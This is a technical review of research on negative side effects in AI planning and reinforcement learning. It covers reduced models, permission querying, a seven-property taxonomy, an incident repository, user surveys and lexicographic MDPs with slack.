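A planner can obey an instruction to keep the rug clean only if its model includes the fact that pushing the box over the rug dirties the rug. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues introduced the term "negative side effects" for damage an agent does to one part of its environment while optimizing an objective about another part. They were writing about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Researchers who planned with Markov decision processes soon adopted the term and attributed side effects to faults in the agent's model.

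### Why models are incomplete

Designers leave out details that seem irrelevant to the task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* describes a hypothetical self-driving car whose designers carefully tested whether it follows traffic rules and yields to pedestrians. It still drives through puddles at full speed and splashes people beside the road, because slowing down would only delay it. The survey also reports a real case from 2016, in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. A newspaper headline quoted the manufacturer as saying "we see this a lot".

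A model can also work where its designers tested it but fail elsewhere. In South Korea in 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and locked onto it. The problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that would not move from the street. The cars were meant to avoid obstacles, but their model did not include the fact that edging forward startles a bird. The developers added this later.

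Sometimes designers don't know what users will object to. The closest documented case is probably a lane-keeping system that swerved left and right several times to work out where the car was in its lane. The swerving helped the car with its task but could frighten the driver, especially on hilly and winding roads.

A designer who avoided all these mistakes would still face the ramification and qualification problems, and might have to simplify the model because planning with the full one takes too long. In that last case, the designer has the missing information and chooses to leave it out.

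### Dropping outcomes to save time

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, studied this kind of simplification in MDPs where the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which makes large problems slow to solve. A reduced model makes the problem smaller by leaving out some outcomes of actions. It replaces θ(s, a), the set of states that action a can lead to from state s, with a subset θ′(s, a) ⊆ θ(s, a), and the planner rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

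The most drastic version keeps only the most likely outcome, which removes chance from the problem. If the agent reaches a state that its policy doesn't cover, it stops and plans again from there. A planner of this general kind, FF-Replan, won the 2004 probabilistic planning competition, and many researchers then worked on better ways to choose the outcomes.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give the example of a robot on a sidewalk next to a street. It has a 10% chance of sliding onto the street at high speed and a 2% chance at low speed. A reduced model that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action leaves out the slide at both speeds, so it gives the robot no reason to slow down. If these chances apply to each move, the robot has a 65% chance of sliding onto the street at least once in ten fast moves, compared with 18% in ten slow moves. When it does slide, it has no action ready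 and must work out a new plan in traffic.

Earlier work on reduced models had assumed that an agent can replan anywhere. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein instead let a person mark the states in which stopping to think is risky, and defined the negative side effects of a reduced model M′ as

NSE(M′) = {s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0, D(s′) is true, and s′ ∉ θ′(s, a)},

where D(s′) means that deliberating in s′ is risky. These are the risky states that the agent can really reach but that the reduced model leaves out. By this definition, sliding onto the street is not itself the side effect. A robot that slides with an action ready, such as driving straight back, has caused none.

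The planner needs the full set of outcomes one or more steps before the risky states, in the states from which the robot can slide onto the street. Using the full model only in the risky states is too late, because the planner does not plan for the street if no action in its model leads there. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore proposed a "0/1 reduced model", which includes either one outcome or all of them for each action in each state.

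Finding the best places to use the full model would take longer than solving the reduced problem, so the program estimates them. It generates small sample problems by random walks, solves them, and calculates how often states with certain features lead to a risky one. In the experiments, it used thirty samples and chose the full model wherever the estimated frequency was at least 0.25. A state from which the robot reaches the street only one time in ten would keep the simplified model.

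They tested the method on charging an electric car, using four months of data from an American university campus, and on two standard problems, driving round a racetrack and sailing in changeable wind. The table gives five of their sixteen results, each averaged over 100 simulated runs. The first three columns of numbers show how often the agent reached a risky state with no action to carry out.

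| Problem | Most likely outcome only | Two outcomes | One or all outcomes | Extra cost, one or all | Planning time saved, one or all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging, third reward function | 19.42 | 8.24 | 0 | 9.59% | 28.54% |
| Racetrack, Square-3 | 20.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.26% | 99.59% |
| Racetrack, Ring-5 | 26.20 | 11.58 | 17.00 | 17.17% | 94.35% |
| Sailing, size 40, goal in the middle | 9.59 | 33.15 | 1.11 | 3.08% | 85.01% |
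| Sailing, size 80, goal in the middle | 52.9 | 11.61 | 0 | 4.99% | 96.67% |

The 0/1 model had the fewest side effects, or tied for the fewest, in fourteen of the sixteen problems, all but the two racetracks in the table. The cost of its policies was at most about 17% above the optimum, compared with up to 88% when planning with only the most likely outcome. The time saved on car charging was modest, between 21% and 46%. In the sailing problems, adding detail in the wrong places could fail to help or even do harm. On the size-40 problem in the table, keeping two outcomes everywhere led to more than three times as many side effects as keeping one.

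All this requires a full model that includes the dangerous outcome, and a person who can describe the states in which replanning is risky. The program could put the slide back only because someone had already modelled it.

### Asking which changes are allowed

Another kind of agent correctly predicts that it will dirty the rug, but doesn't know whether the owner minds. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe the world by features, which are like fluents but can have more than two values. The agent sorts them into free features (which it may change), locked features (which it must not change) and unknown features. It treats unknown features as locked until somebody tells it otherwise.

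This is protection by default, with the free features as the exemptions. The planner enforces it by linear programming. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and let r(s, a) be the reward. The planner maximizes

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), with x(s, a) = 0 wherever s has a changed locked or unknown feature.

Further constraints make the visits consistent with the transition probabilities. Zhang and colleagues call the result a safely-optimal policy, the best policy that never changes anything without permission. This policy may be very slow, so the agent can improve it by asking the user about some of the unknown features. They assume that the agent may interrupt the user only once, to ask about at most k features.

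The agent first finds the best policy for each relevant combination of permissions. It keeps only the features that at least one of these policies changes and discards the rest. For example, if none of the best routes moves the lamp, the agent does not need to ask the owner about it.

Suppose that a robot has four routes to L2, and that the rug, a closed door and a crate are its unknown features:

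- Crossing the rug and opening the door takes 2 minutes.
- Crossing the rug but leaving the door closed takes 3 minutes.
- Moving the crate takes 4 minutes.
- A long detour takes 10 minutes and changes none of the three.

The robot may ask about two features. The fastest route changes the rug and the door, so a greedy robot would ask about those. But if the owner protects the rug and would have let the robot move the crate, the robot has to take the 10-minute detour, when a better question would have led to a 4-minute route. The 6-minute difference is its regret.

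For a question Q, the maximum regret is

MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)],

where C is the set of features that the owner would really allow the robot to change, Q′ is any other question of the same size, and u is the value of the best safe policy after the answer. Here the value is minus the time taken.

| Features in the question | Worst case: what the owner would allow | Time after this question | Time after the best question | Regret |
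|---|---|---|---|---|
| rug and door | crate only | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| door and crate | rug and door | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| rug and crate | rug and door | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The minimax-regret question is the one with the smallest maximum regret, so the robot asks about the rug and the crate. It gives up any chance of the fastest route, but its route will be at most a minute slower than the one a better question would have allowed.

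Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds such a question, and tested it in 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. The algorithm always matched an exhaustive search, which became much slower as the number of carpets the robot could ask about grew. A greedy method did nearly as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets or almost all of them. It fell furthest behind when ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four.

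### When no safe plan is known

Minimax regret improves on a safe policy that the agent already has, so it can't help an agent that has none, although the 2020 survey presents it as the remedy for that case. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) treats that case separately. It requires the robot to reach its goal, since standing still would otherwise count as a safe policy. The robot asks its owner about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, and it tries to minimize the average number of questions. It also needs an estimate of how likely the owner is to permit each change.

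Take away the detour, and suppose that every route now goes through the door. After the door, the robot must either cross the rug or move the crate. The owner allows opening the door with probability 0.5, and each of the other changes with probability 0.6. A robot that starts with the likeliest permission asks about the rug or the crate first, and needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the door, half the time the answer is no and it can stop at once, because both routes are closed. Otherwise it asks about the rug, and about the crate only if the rug is locked. The average is

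0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 questions.

To find such an order without trying them all, the robot keeps two lists. One contains the features that each route changes, here {door, rug} and {door, crate}. If every set on this list includes a locked feature, no safe policy exists. The other contains the smallest sets of features that would block every route if they were all locked, here {door} and {rug, crate}. If every set on this second list includes a free feature, there is a safe policy. The robot scores a feature by how much of each list an answer would settle:

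- Door: 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75
- Rug or crate: 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5

In each line, the first term is for a "yes" and the second for a "no". The door scores higher, so the robot asks about it first.

Using this score can make the robot ask more questions than necessary. If the owner would allow the door with probability 0.9 but the rug and the crate with probability 0.1 each, the robot still asks about the door first and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second score, which takes more computation, also accounts for the probability that a safe policy exists. With this score, the robot asks about the rug and the crate first and needs 2.09 questions on average.

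In 200 trials for each setting, on grids with up to 14 carpets, choosing questions by either score required close to the smallest possible number of questions. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal question took about 41 seconds, and computing the scores took far less time.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot can't infer from permission to change one feature whether it may change another, so it might ask about each of forty rugs in turn. They also have the robot stop and report failure if no safe policy exists. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that stopping doesn't suit a robot that should finish its task with as little damage as possible. The more basic limitation is that the robot can only ask about changes it predicts.

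### A definition that includes the environment

In their 2022 article, Saisubramanian and colleagues gave a definition meant for agents that know nothing in advance about their side effects. A trajectory ζ is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them, and E is the environment in which the agent works. A negative side effect is an event that occurs when the agent follows ζ in E, with probability

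N(ζ, E), a number between 0 and 1.

The environment appears separately because the agent may describe events identically in two places. If the robot's model has no fluent for the rug, its trajectory with a muddy box looks the same in a room with a rug and in a bare one, but N is 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. N can also lie between 0 and 1. For the robot that scratches the wall in 20% of its slips, a trajectory with one slip has N = 0.2.

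Some researchers call a side effect Markovian if it appears immediately after a single action, as when a muddy box dirties the rug. Wearing a hole in the rug by crossing it every day is not Markovian, because the hole results from many crossings.

A second function gives the penalty for a trajectory in an environment. Its parameter θ represents how much the user tolerates, so two owners can assign different penalties to the same muddy rug.

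The formula specifies how likely an event is but gives no test for whether the event is negative, so someone has to decide which events are negative before N means anything. It also leaves out the agent's model, although Saisubramanian and colleagues describe negative side effects elsewhere in the article as unmodelled. Taken literally, the formula would also cover Zhang's robot dirtying a carpet when it knows it will do so.

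They expect users to estimate N by watching the agent and its surroundings. This is easy for the rug. But if each push has a 2% chance of scratching the wall, an observer would have to watch about 150 pushes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one scratch. The observer would also have to look at the wall and realize that the robot made the mark.

### Repairing and learning models, 2025 and 2026

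Much recent work on incomplete models starts from a plan that failed. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) uses counter-example plans to correct a planning model. *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* (Sheng and Bercher, 2026) replaces lists of desired and undesired plans with formulas about how a plan unfolds, since one formula can cover infinitely many plans. An owner could presumably use such a formula to exclude every plan that crosses the rug, but would first have to notice the dirt.

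*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a robot that forms hypotheses about the objects, predicates or effects that its model lacks and that it needs to reach its goal. It plans with these hypotheses and checks them as it acts. Similarly, the survey *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) found that most research on changing a model's actions aims to make an unsolvable task solvable. The box-pushing robot's plan already reaches its goal, so nothing would prompt such a repair.

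An agent that learns every effect of its actions is more likely to discover that pushing a muddy box dirties a rug. In *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent starts with a set of predicates and the names of its actions, and learns the preconditions and effects by trying the actions. The effects can involve objects that the action's description doesn't name, such as a cup on top of the box. The agent could learn about the dirty rug if one of its predicates described whether rugs are clean, but it would probably have to dirty a rug to learn this.

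Simulation can avoid that drawback if the predictions are good enough. The agent in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) uses a model to predict the results of each action it is considering. It discards any action predicted to violate a safety condition within a fixed number of steps, and defers if none are left. A person must supply the safety condition, and the agent can check it only against predicted observations.

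When an agent's observation differs from its prediction, its model may be missing an effect. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against always blaming the model, because the observation may be out of date, something else may have disturbed the scene, or the agent may not have carried out the action as planned. If a robot finds mud on the rug after delivering a box, it may have brought the mud in with the box, or somebody may have walked across the rug in dirty shoes.

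## Classifying negative side effects, 2020 and 2021

The best response to a side effect depends on what kind it is. If a robot gets mud on a rug, its owner could take the robot out of service, teach it to go around the rug, roll the rug up or put up with the dirt. Sandhya Saisubramanian, Shlomo Zilberstein and Ece Kamar proposed seven properties for comparing side effects, focusing on those that people discover only once the agent is in use. Their survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, was first released in August 2020 and appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2021.

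### Severity and reversibility

Severity ranges from mild effects that people can largely ignore to safety-critical failures that force the developer to suspend the system. A self-driving car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals is an example of a safety-critical failure. A car that splashes pedestrians falls in the middle, since it causes real harm but probably not enough to be taken off the road. The three researchers conjecture that many side effects lie in this middle range.

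The remedies differ because a developer who redesigns the car's reward function has to retest the whole car, in case it now drives worse or poses new risks. To reduce splashing, the developer can add a penalty to a model that already works, and the car can stay in service while it adapts.

The definition of the most severe category is slightly circular. If a safety-critical effect is one that requires suspension, the label cannot help a developer decide whether to suspend. The severity of milder effects depends partly on the user's judgement.

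An effect is reversible if the agent or somebody else can undo it or cancel its impact. For example, a painter can cover marks on a wall, but nobody can unbreak a vase. If the robot itself can reverse the effect, its planner can add a clean-up step, as Weld and Etzioni's did. Otherwise, the robot has to prevent the effect or somebody has to be available to repair the damage.

This definition does not limit who makes the repair or what it costs. The dirty rug is reversible if the owner pays a cleaner, but Saisubramanian and colleagues treat the side effects in their box-pushing experiments as irreversible because the robot cannot undo them. Replacing a cheap vase may also cost less than cleaning a good rug. The label is therefore not much use to a designer without information about who will make the repair and what it will cost.

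### Avoidability

If every road to the destination has puddles, a car cannot avoid driving through them. The 2022 article by Saisubramanian and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test. A side effect is avoidable in environment E if some policy π completes the task and

N(ζ, E) = 0 for every trajectory ζ that π can produce,

where N is the probability of the side effect. In the small room, if pushes never slip, the four-push route passes the test, so dirtying the rug is avoidable. If the rug covers the whole floor, no policy passes.

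A designer can forbid an avoidable side effect, but forbidding an unavoidable one would stop the robot from delivering the box. For unavoidable effects, someone has to decide how much damage is acceptable, or how much time the robot may spend reducing it.

The test counts a side effect as avoidable only if the robot can be certain of avoiding it, however much time or effort that takes. Suppose every route includes at least one push with a 1% chance of sliding the box onto the rug. Dirtying the rug then counts as unavoidable, even if a careful robot could keep it clean on 99 trips out of 100. Scratching a wall that runs along both routes is also unavoidable, although the shorter route causes only about half as many scratches. But if a detour is sure to keep the rug clean, the dirt counts as avoidable, even if the detour takes ten times as long. A designer would learn more from the lowest probability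 of the side effect that the robot can achieve, and the time or effort required.

### Frequency and chance

Frequency is how often the effect occurs where the agent works. Stochasticity is whether the effect always follows when the conditions for it arise. A muddy box always dirties a rug, so that effect is deterministic, but it is frequent only where rugs cover much of the floor. Scratches from the robot's occasional slips are probabilistic.

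An average over all users can mislead, because an effect that is rare overall may happen every day in a few homes. Developers who test in bare rooms would miss it and would do better to collect reports from the homes where it occurs. Probabilistic effects also make feedback less reliable, because someone who watches one push and sees no scratch may approve an action that scratches the wall a week later.

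Whether an effect looks probabilistic depends on what the agent's model includes. Suppose half the boxes are muddy and the robot's model has no fluent for mud. Pushes that are identical in the model will then dirty the rug only some of the time. When one state in the model stands for several real ones, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using the expected penalty. If pushing a muddy box over the rug carries a penalty of 10 and pushing a clean one carries none, the robot applies a penalty of 5 to every push over the rug. It is therefore too cautious with clean boxes and not cautious enough with muddy ones.

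### Observing an effect and recognizing it

Both a side effect and the conditions that cause it can be fully observable, partially observable or unobservable. In the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, a state records the robot's position, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface under it, but not dirt. The robot can still learn from penalties to avoid the rug, because it can connect them with pushing a box over that type of surface.

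The state in the experiments in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* also leaves out the surface. A robot with that model could link the penalty only to particular squares, so what it learned would be out of date once somebody moved the rug.

An agent can observe an effect without recognizing that it is unwanted, and better sensors would not fix this. To recognize that the scratch it left on a wall is unwanted, a robot needs feedback from a person or enough general knowledge to infer that people dislike scratched walls. With feedback, an agent can even learn to avoid an effect that it never observes, as long as it can observe what triggers the effect.

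### Effects that stop the task

The seventh property, which the researchers called exclusivity, is whether the side effect prevents the agent from completing its task. The seagulls in Boston stopped the self-driving cars, whereas the muddy rug does not stop the robot from delivering the box. Somebody usually investigates when a task fails, but a designer who checks only whether the box arrived will not notice the rug.

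The South Korean vacuum cleaner that caught a sleeping woman's hair differs from the box-pushing robot on most of the seven properties. According to the incident repository at Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* page, the fire department rescued her and she escaped serious injury. The repository does not apply the taxonomy to its cases, but the definitions suggest roughly this classification:

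| Property | Muddy box on the rug | Hair in the vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild to moderate, depending on the owner | close to safety-critical |
| Reversibility | reversible, if somebody can wash the rug | partly: rescuers could free her, but an injury might have lasted |
| Avoidability | avoidable, by the four-push route | avoidable, if the robot can clean when nobody is on the floor |
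| Frequency | common where rugs cover much of the floor | rare overall, likelier where people sleep on the floor |
| Stochasticity | deterministic | probably probabilistic |
| Observability | surface observed, dirt not observed | partial: the robot detected something but took it for dust |
| Exclusivity | task completed | task not completed |

The severity of the second case depends on whether we judge it by what happened or by what could have happened, and the definition doesn't specify which. Frequency and avoidability can change when a robot moves to another house, so a classification made in the laboratory may be wrong in a customer's house.

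### What the methods covered by 2021

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* also compares ten methods from 2017 to 2021 by the side effects they handle. For each property, a method either requires one particular value or is indifferent. The totals are:

| Property | Value that some methods require | Methods that require it | Indifferent methods |
|---|---|---|---|
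| Severity | not safety-critical | 2 | 8 |
| Reversibility | irreversible | 6 | 4 |
| Avoidability | avoidable | 2 | 8 |
| Frequency | frequent | 6 | 4 |
| Stochasticity | deterministic | 8 | 2 |
| Observability | observable | 6 | 4 |
| Exclusivity | does not prevent the task | 6 | 4 |

None of the ten methods covers a probabilistic effect that the agent cannot observe, such as an occasional scratch on the wall behind the robot. Only two methods, both by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, handle both probabilistic and deterministic effects, and both require the agent to observe the effect. The four methods that handle both rare and common effects also require observation, so rare effects that the agent doesn't observe are left out too.

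Partial observation was still an open problem. Suppose a robot with poor sensors believes there is a 60% chance that the box is on the rug. It pushes the box, and its owner objects. The owner is reacting to what actually happened, but the robot can link the objection only to its uncertain belief. The next time it has the same belief, the box may be on bare floor and the owner may approve. How cautious the robot becomes depends on how it combines the two reactions.

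Although the table lists eight methods as indifferent to severity, a note beneath the original comparison says that the methods generally target significant effects that are not safety-critical. One exception is a 2017 method by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the agent assumes that the designer may have specified the wrong reward function and tries to infer the intended one. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this method better suited to safety-critical effects, which justify suspending the system, but it does not scale to large, complex problems.

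The label "indifferent" can also make a method look better than it is. The comparison labels the 2020 method of Zhang, Durfee and Singh indifferent to avoidability, although their agent gives up when an effect is unavoidable. In their 2022 article, Saisubramanian and colleagues wrote that the earlier approaches all target avoidable effects, but the comparison lists only two that require effects to be avoidable.

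The taxonomy seems to have changed little since. In a talk on side effects, Ashton (2022) listed six of the properties and left out exclusivity, and no survey up to 2026 appears to have replaced the list. Ashton also pointed out that harm outside physical systems is not always immediately obvious, which suggests delay as an eighth property. The 2021 survey mentions that a recommender system might affect people's health or cognitive ability only later, but its taxonomy does not distinguish such harm from an immediate effect like a splash. The 2022 article comes closer by treating immediate, or Markovian, side effects separately.

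### A repository of real incidents

Researchers had tested most of these methods on small grid worlds, so Saisubramanian and her colleagues set up a public repository to supply more realistic cases. Anyone can submit a case through an online form, and the team reviews it before adding it. An entry gives the agent's task, the side effect, the place, the date and a link to the original report. Most entries also record whether the agent completed its task, which is the only one of the seven properties that has its own field.

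Saisubramanian or Kamar contributed each of the seven entries on the list at Oregon State University, and the latest incident is from November 2020. Besides the cases described earlier, the list includes vacuum cleaners that chipped paint off the bottoms of doors. In another entry, Amazon's voice assistant heard somebody on television ask for a dollhouse and ordered dollhouses for people watching the broadcast. The agent completed its task or kept its other functions in four cases and was stopped in two, and the outcome of the remaining case is unspecified.

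That last entry is about Facebook's moderation software, which mistakenly blocked advertisements from many small businesses. It fits the definition poorly, because software that rejects acceptable advertisements is doing its assigned task badly, and the survey excludes system failures. The repository's seven hand-picked incidents can be used as examples for experiments, but not to estimate how common each kind of side effect is.

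### What users said they would tolerate

Because severity depends partly on users, Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein surveyed users for *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (2021). They recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and checked their English and their familiarity with AI. They invited 300 of these people to answer questions about a household robot and a self-driving car, choosing only people over 30 because older participants are less likely to game a survey. The robot sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The car drives fast through potholes, giving its passengers a bumpy ride, and brakes hard at stop signs.

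After discarding incomplete answers and any that took less than a minute, they had 183 valid responses for each system, according to Saisubramanian, in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* describes what is evidently the same survey with 180 responses for each, and gives these percentages:

| Response | Household robot | Self-driving car |
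|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% | 87.77% for bumps, 57.22% for hard braking |
| Gave a tolerance score of at least 3 out of 5 | 66.11% | 75% |
| Trust unaffected | 52.22% | 50.55% |
| Trust may suffer if the effect does not diminish over time | 34.44% | 42.78% |
| Would modify the surroundings or the car | 74.45% | 92.5% |
| Of those, would pay for the modification | 64.39% | 62.04% |

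The modification was a $10 protective sheet for the robot and, for the car, a $50 sensor that detects potholes and limits speed. The last two rows together show that about 48% of all participants would buy the sheet and about 57% would buy the sensor.

The gap of about 30 percentage points between bumps and hard braking supports the idea that tolerance depends on severity. But nearly six in ten participants would tolerate the braking and the rest would not, so no single penalty would suit everyone. Participants were also judging descriptions of side effects rather than experiencing them, and they might become less patient if they had to wipe the wall every day or if their car braked hard at every stop sign on the way to work.

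The researchers also found that participants were willing to help the system, and Saisubramanian describes feedback as the simplest way for them to do so. Participants were generally willing to let the agent take a longer, slower route to reduce its side effects, especially when the agent was the car, perhaps because human drivers also take detours to avoid bumpy roads.

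## Ranking the task above side effects, with a limit on the sacrifice, since 2020

People may accept a slower robot that makes less mess, but a planner needs a limit on how much slower. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) sets this limit with the slack, the largest loss of expected reward on the main task that the agent may accept to reduce its side effects. Within that limit, the agent does as little damage as it can. The three researchers developed the method further in their 2022 article.

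### Rewards in order of priority

The framework came from research on cars that can drive themselves only on some roads. The driver wants to arrive soon but also to avoid driving while tired. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) represents these goals with a lexicographic MDP, which has several reward functions in strict order of priority. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, which sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to separate words that share the first.

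The order of the objectives can depend on the state. In one driving example, saving time comes first while the driver is attentive, and avoiding fatigue comes first once the driver is tired. The example allows a slack of ten seconds in the expected travel time. On a street map of Boston, the resulting policy takes the direct route when the driver is attentive and a longer route, on roads where the car can drive itself, when the driver is tired. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian have since worked on lexicographic preferences that vary with the context.

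For side effects, two objectives are enough: the task first, and the penalty for side effects second. The planner begins by solving the task alone. It then discards every action that loses too much on the task, and keeps

A₂(s) = {a : max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η}, with η = (1 − γ)δ.

Here Q₁(s, a) is the expected task reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally for the task afterwards. The maximum is over all actions a′, δ is the slack and γ is the discount factor. The local tolerance η is the most that any single action may lose. From the remaining actions, the planner chooses those with the lowest expected penalty.

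The factor 1 − γ keeps small losses from adding up to more than the slack, δ. If the agent loses η at every step forever, its total loss is η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ.

### How much slack a clean rug needs

The user normally chooses the slack, but *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* also gives an algorithm for the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether:

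1. Solve the task as usual and record the expected reward from the start.
2. Remove every action that causes a side effect, and solve the task again.
3. If there is still a solution, the slack is the difference between the two expected rewards. If not, the slack is infinite.

Suppose that in a larger room the box-pushing robot needs 10 steps to cross the rug and 14 to go around it. Each step takes one unit of time, and γ is 0.95, as in the researchers' experiments. The discounted time for n steps is (1 − 0.95ⁿ)/0.05, which is 8.03 for the direct route and 10.25 for the detour. The slack is the difference, about 2.22.

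The second step of the algorithm removes an action even if it rarely causes damage. If every push has a 2% chance of scratching the wall, the algorithm removes every push and returns an infinite slack. The researchers limited their study to side effects that always follow from certain actions in certain states, so this case did not arise.

### The detour that the tolerance forbids

With a slack of 2.22, the local tolerance is 0.05 × 2.22, or about 0.11. If the robot starts the detour with one step sideways on an open floor, the whole trip will take at least 12 steps and cost at least 9.19. That is 1.17 more than the direct route, over ten times the tolerance. If the detour is a corridor with no way back, the first step into it adds the full 2.22. In both cases, the planner rejects the detour and pushes the box across the rug, even though the owner has agreed to exactly this delay.

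Other numbers give the same result whenever keeping the rug clean takes any extra time. A route's total loss is the discounted sum of the losses at its steps. If no step loses more than (1 − γ)δ, a route of T steps loses at most (1 − γᵀ)δ, which is less than δ. But δ is the smallest loss with which the robot can keep the rug clean, so every clean route must contain a step that exceeds the tolerance. The strict tolerance and the slack from the algorithm therefore cannot together produce a clean route.

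Wray and his colleagues describe their bound as a worst-case guarantee and remark that it can be relaxed in practice. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) consider the provably safe values generally too tight to express what users want. They cite a 2015 paper in which Luis Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein found that an algorithm that ignores the bound loses its guarantee but can still be useful. The 2020 paper on side effects and the 2022 article state the rule in its strict form.

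Relaxing the tolerance too far can instead leave the task unfinished. Suppose the designer sets η to the full 2.22. On an open floor, one step in the wrong direction never loses more than 1.85, so the planner permits every step. If the rug blocks every route to the goal, the robot can keep its penalty at zero by pushing the box back and forth on the bare floor forever.

### One limit for the whole trip

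Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein proposed applying the slack once, to the expected cost of the whole trip. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, write this, for two objectives, as

minimize V₂(s₀), subject to V₁(s₀) − V₁*(s₀) ≤ δ,

where s₀ is the initial state, V₁ and V₂ are the expected costs in time and damage, and V₁* is the lowest possible cost in time. The detour around the rug now satisfies the limit exactly. A problem with such a limit is a constrained MDP, and a lexicographic problem with more objectives becomes a series of them.

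The best policy may have to be random. If the owner allows a slack of only 1.11, half the loss from taking the detour, the robot can toss a coin before each trip and go around the rug half the time, which keeps its average loss within the slack. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. An owner may still prefer a deterministic policy, because a robot that spares the rug on some trips and not on others is hard to understand.

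A limit on the whole trip takes more computation than a local tolerance because the simplest method is a linear program over every state. Miura and colleagues used a heuristic search that generates states only as it needs them. They tested it on 30 search-and-rescue problems with nearly 90 million states each, allowing an hour and 2 GB of memory per problem. The linear program solved none, while versions of the search solved 26 to 28 and generated a few thousand states on average.

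They also compared their policies with ones that used a local tolerance set directly rather than calculated from the slack. In a search-and-rescue problem, small changes in the tolerance caused sudden jumps in time and fuel use. On two of three racetracks, both methods reached similar values, though the local method's values fluctuated more. A looser tolerance can therefore work reasonably well, but the owner no longer has a guaranteed limit on how much time the robot will lose.

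### Learning the penalty

A robot whose model leaves out the dirt on the rug has no penalty to minimize. In the researchers' method, the robot therefore collects feedback on its side effects, learns from it to predict the penalty for each action, and plans again with the predicted penalty as its second objective.

The second step uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the penalty from features such as the type of surface. A robot that has learned about one rug can therefore avoid another of the same type. The task's reward function does not change.

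The researchers compared several kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | How the robot gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | a person gives the exact penalty for a randomly chosen action and state | people can rarely give an exact number |
| Strict approval | a person rejects every randomly chosen action that has a side effect | mild and severe effects get the same penalty |
| Lenient approval | a person rejects only actions with severe effects | the robot learns nothing about mild effects |
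| Corrections | a person watches, stops the robot and names an acceptable action | constant supervision, and every other action in that state counts as harmful |
| Demonstrations | a person carries out the whole task a few times | the robot learns nothing about places the person didn't visit |
| Exploration | the robot tries random actions, usually in a simulator | somebody must program the penalties |

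When learning from demonstrations, the robot compares the owner's actions with its own plan and treats every difference as a sign of harm. If the owner goes around the left side of the rug and the robot had planned to go around the right, the robot assigns the maximum penalty to its first step to the right, even though its route would have done no more harm.

### Box-pushing and driving experiments

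The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks, with five 15 × 15 grids for each, and averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution. In the first task, a robot pushed a box and received a penalty of 5 or 10 on surfaces where pushing it did damage. In the second, a car could drive fast at a cost of 1 per move or slowly at a cost of 2. Driving fast through a puddle carried a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby.

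Corrections needed the least feedback. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the penalty after 500 answers. Lenient approval did less well because it left out the mild effects. More demonstrations did not always reduce the penalty further, but they were still better than no feedback. Exploration also worked with a reasonable number of trials, although the robot mostly saw the area around its usual route. The researchers point out that this area is often the one that matters for the task.

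Some tests used as many as 7,000 queries. At five seconds per answer, a person would need almost ten hours to answer 7,000, compared with about 42 minutes for 500.

In some box-pushing problems every route did damage, so the slack algorithm returned infinity. For these, the researchers set the slack to 15% of the task's expected cost, because the algorithm's values for the other problems were typically no higher than that. Strict approval now did worse than before, because a robot that has learned the same penalty for mild and severe damage to a surface has no reason to choose the mild one.

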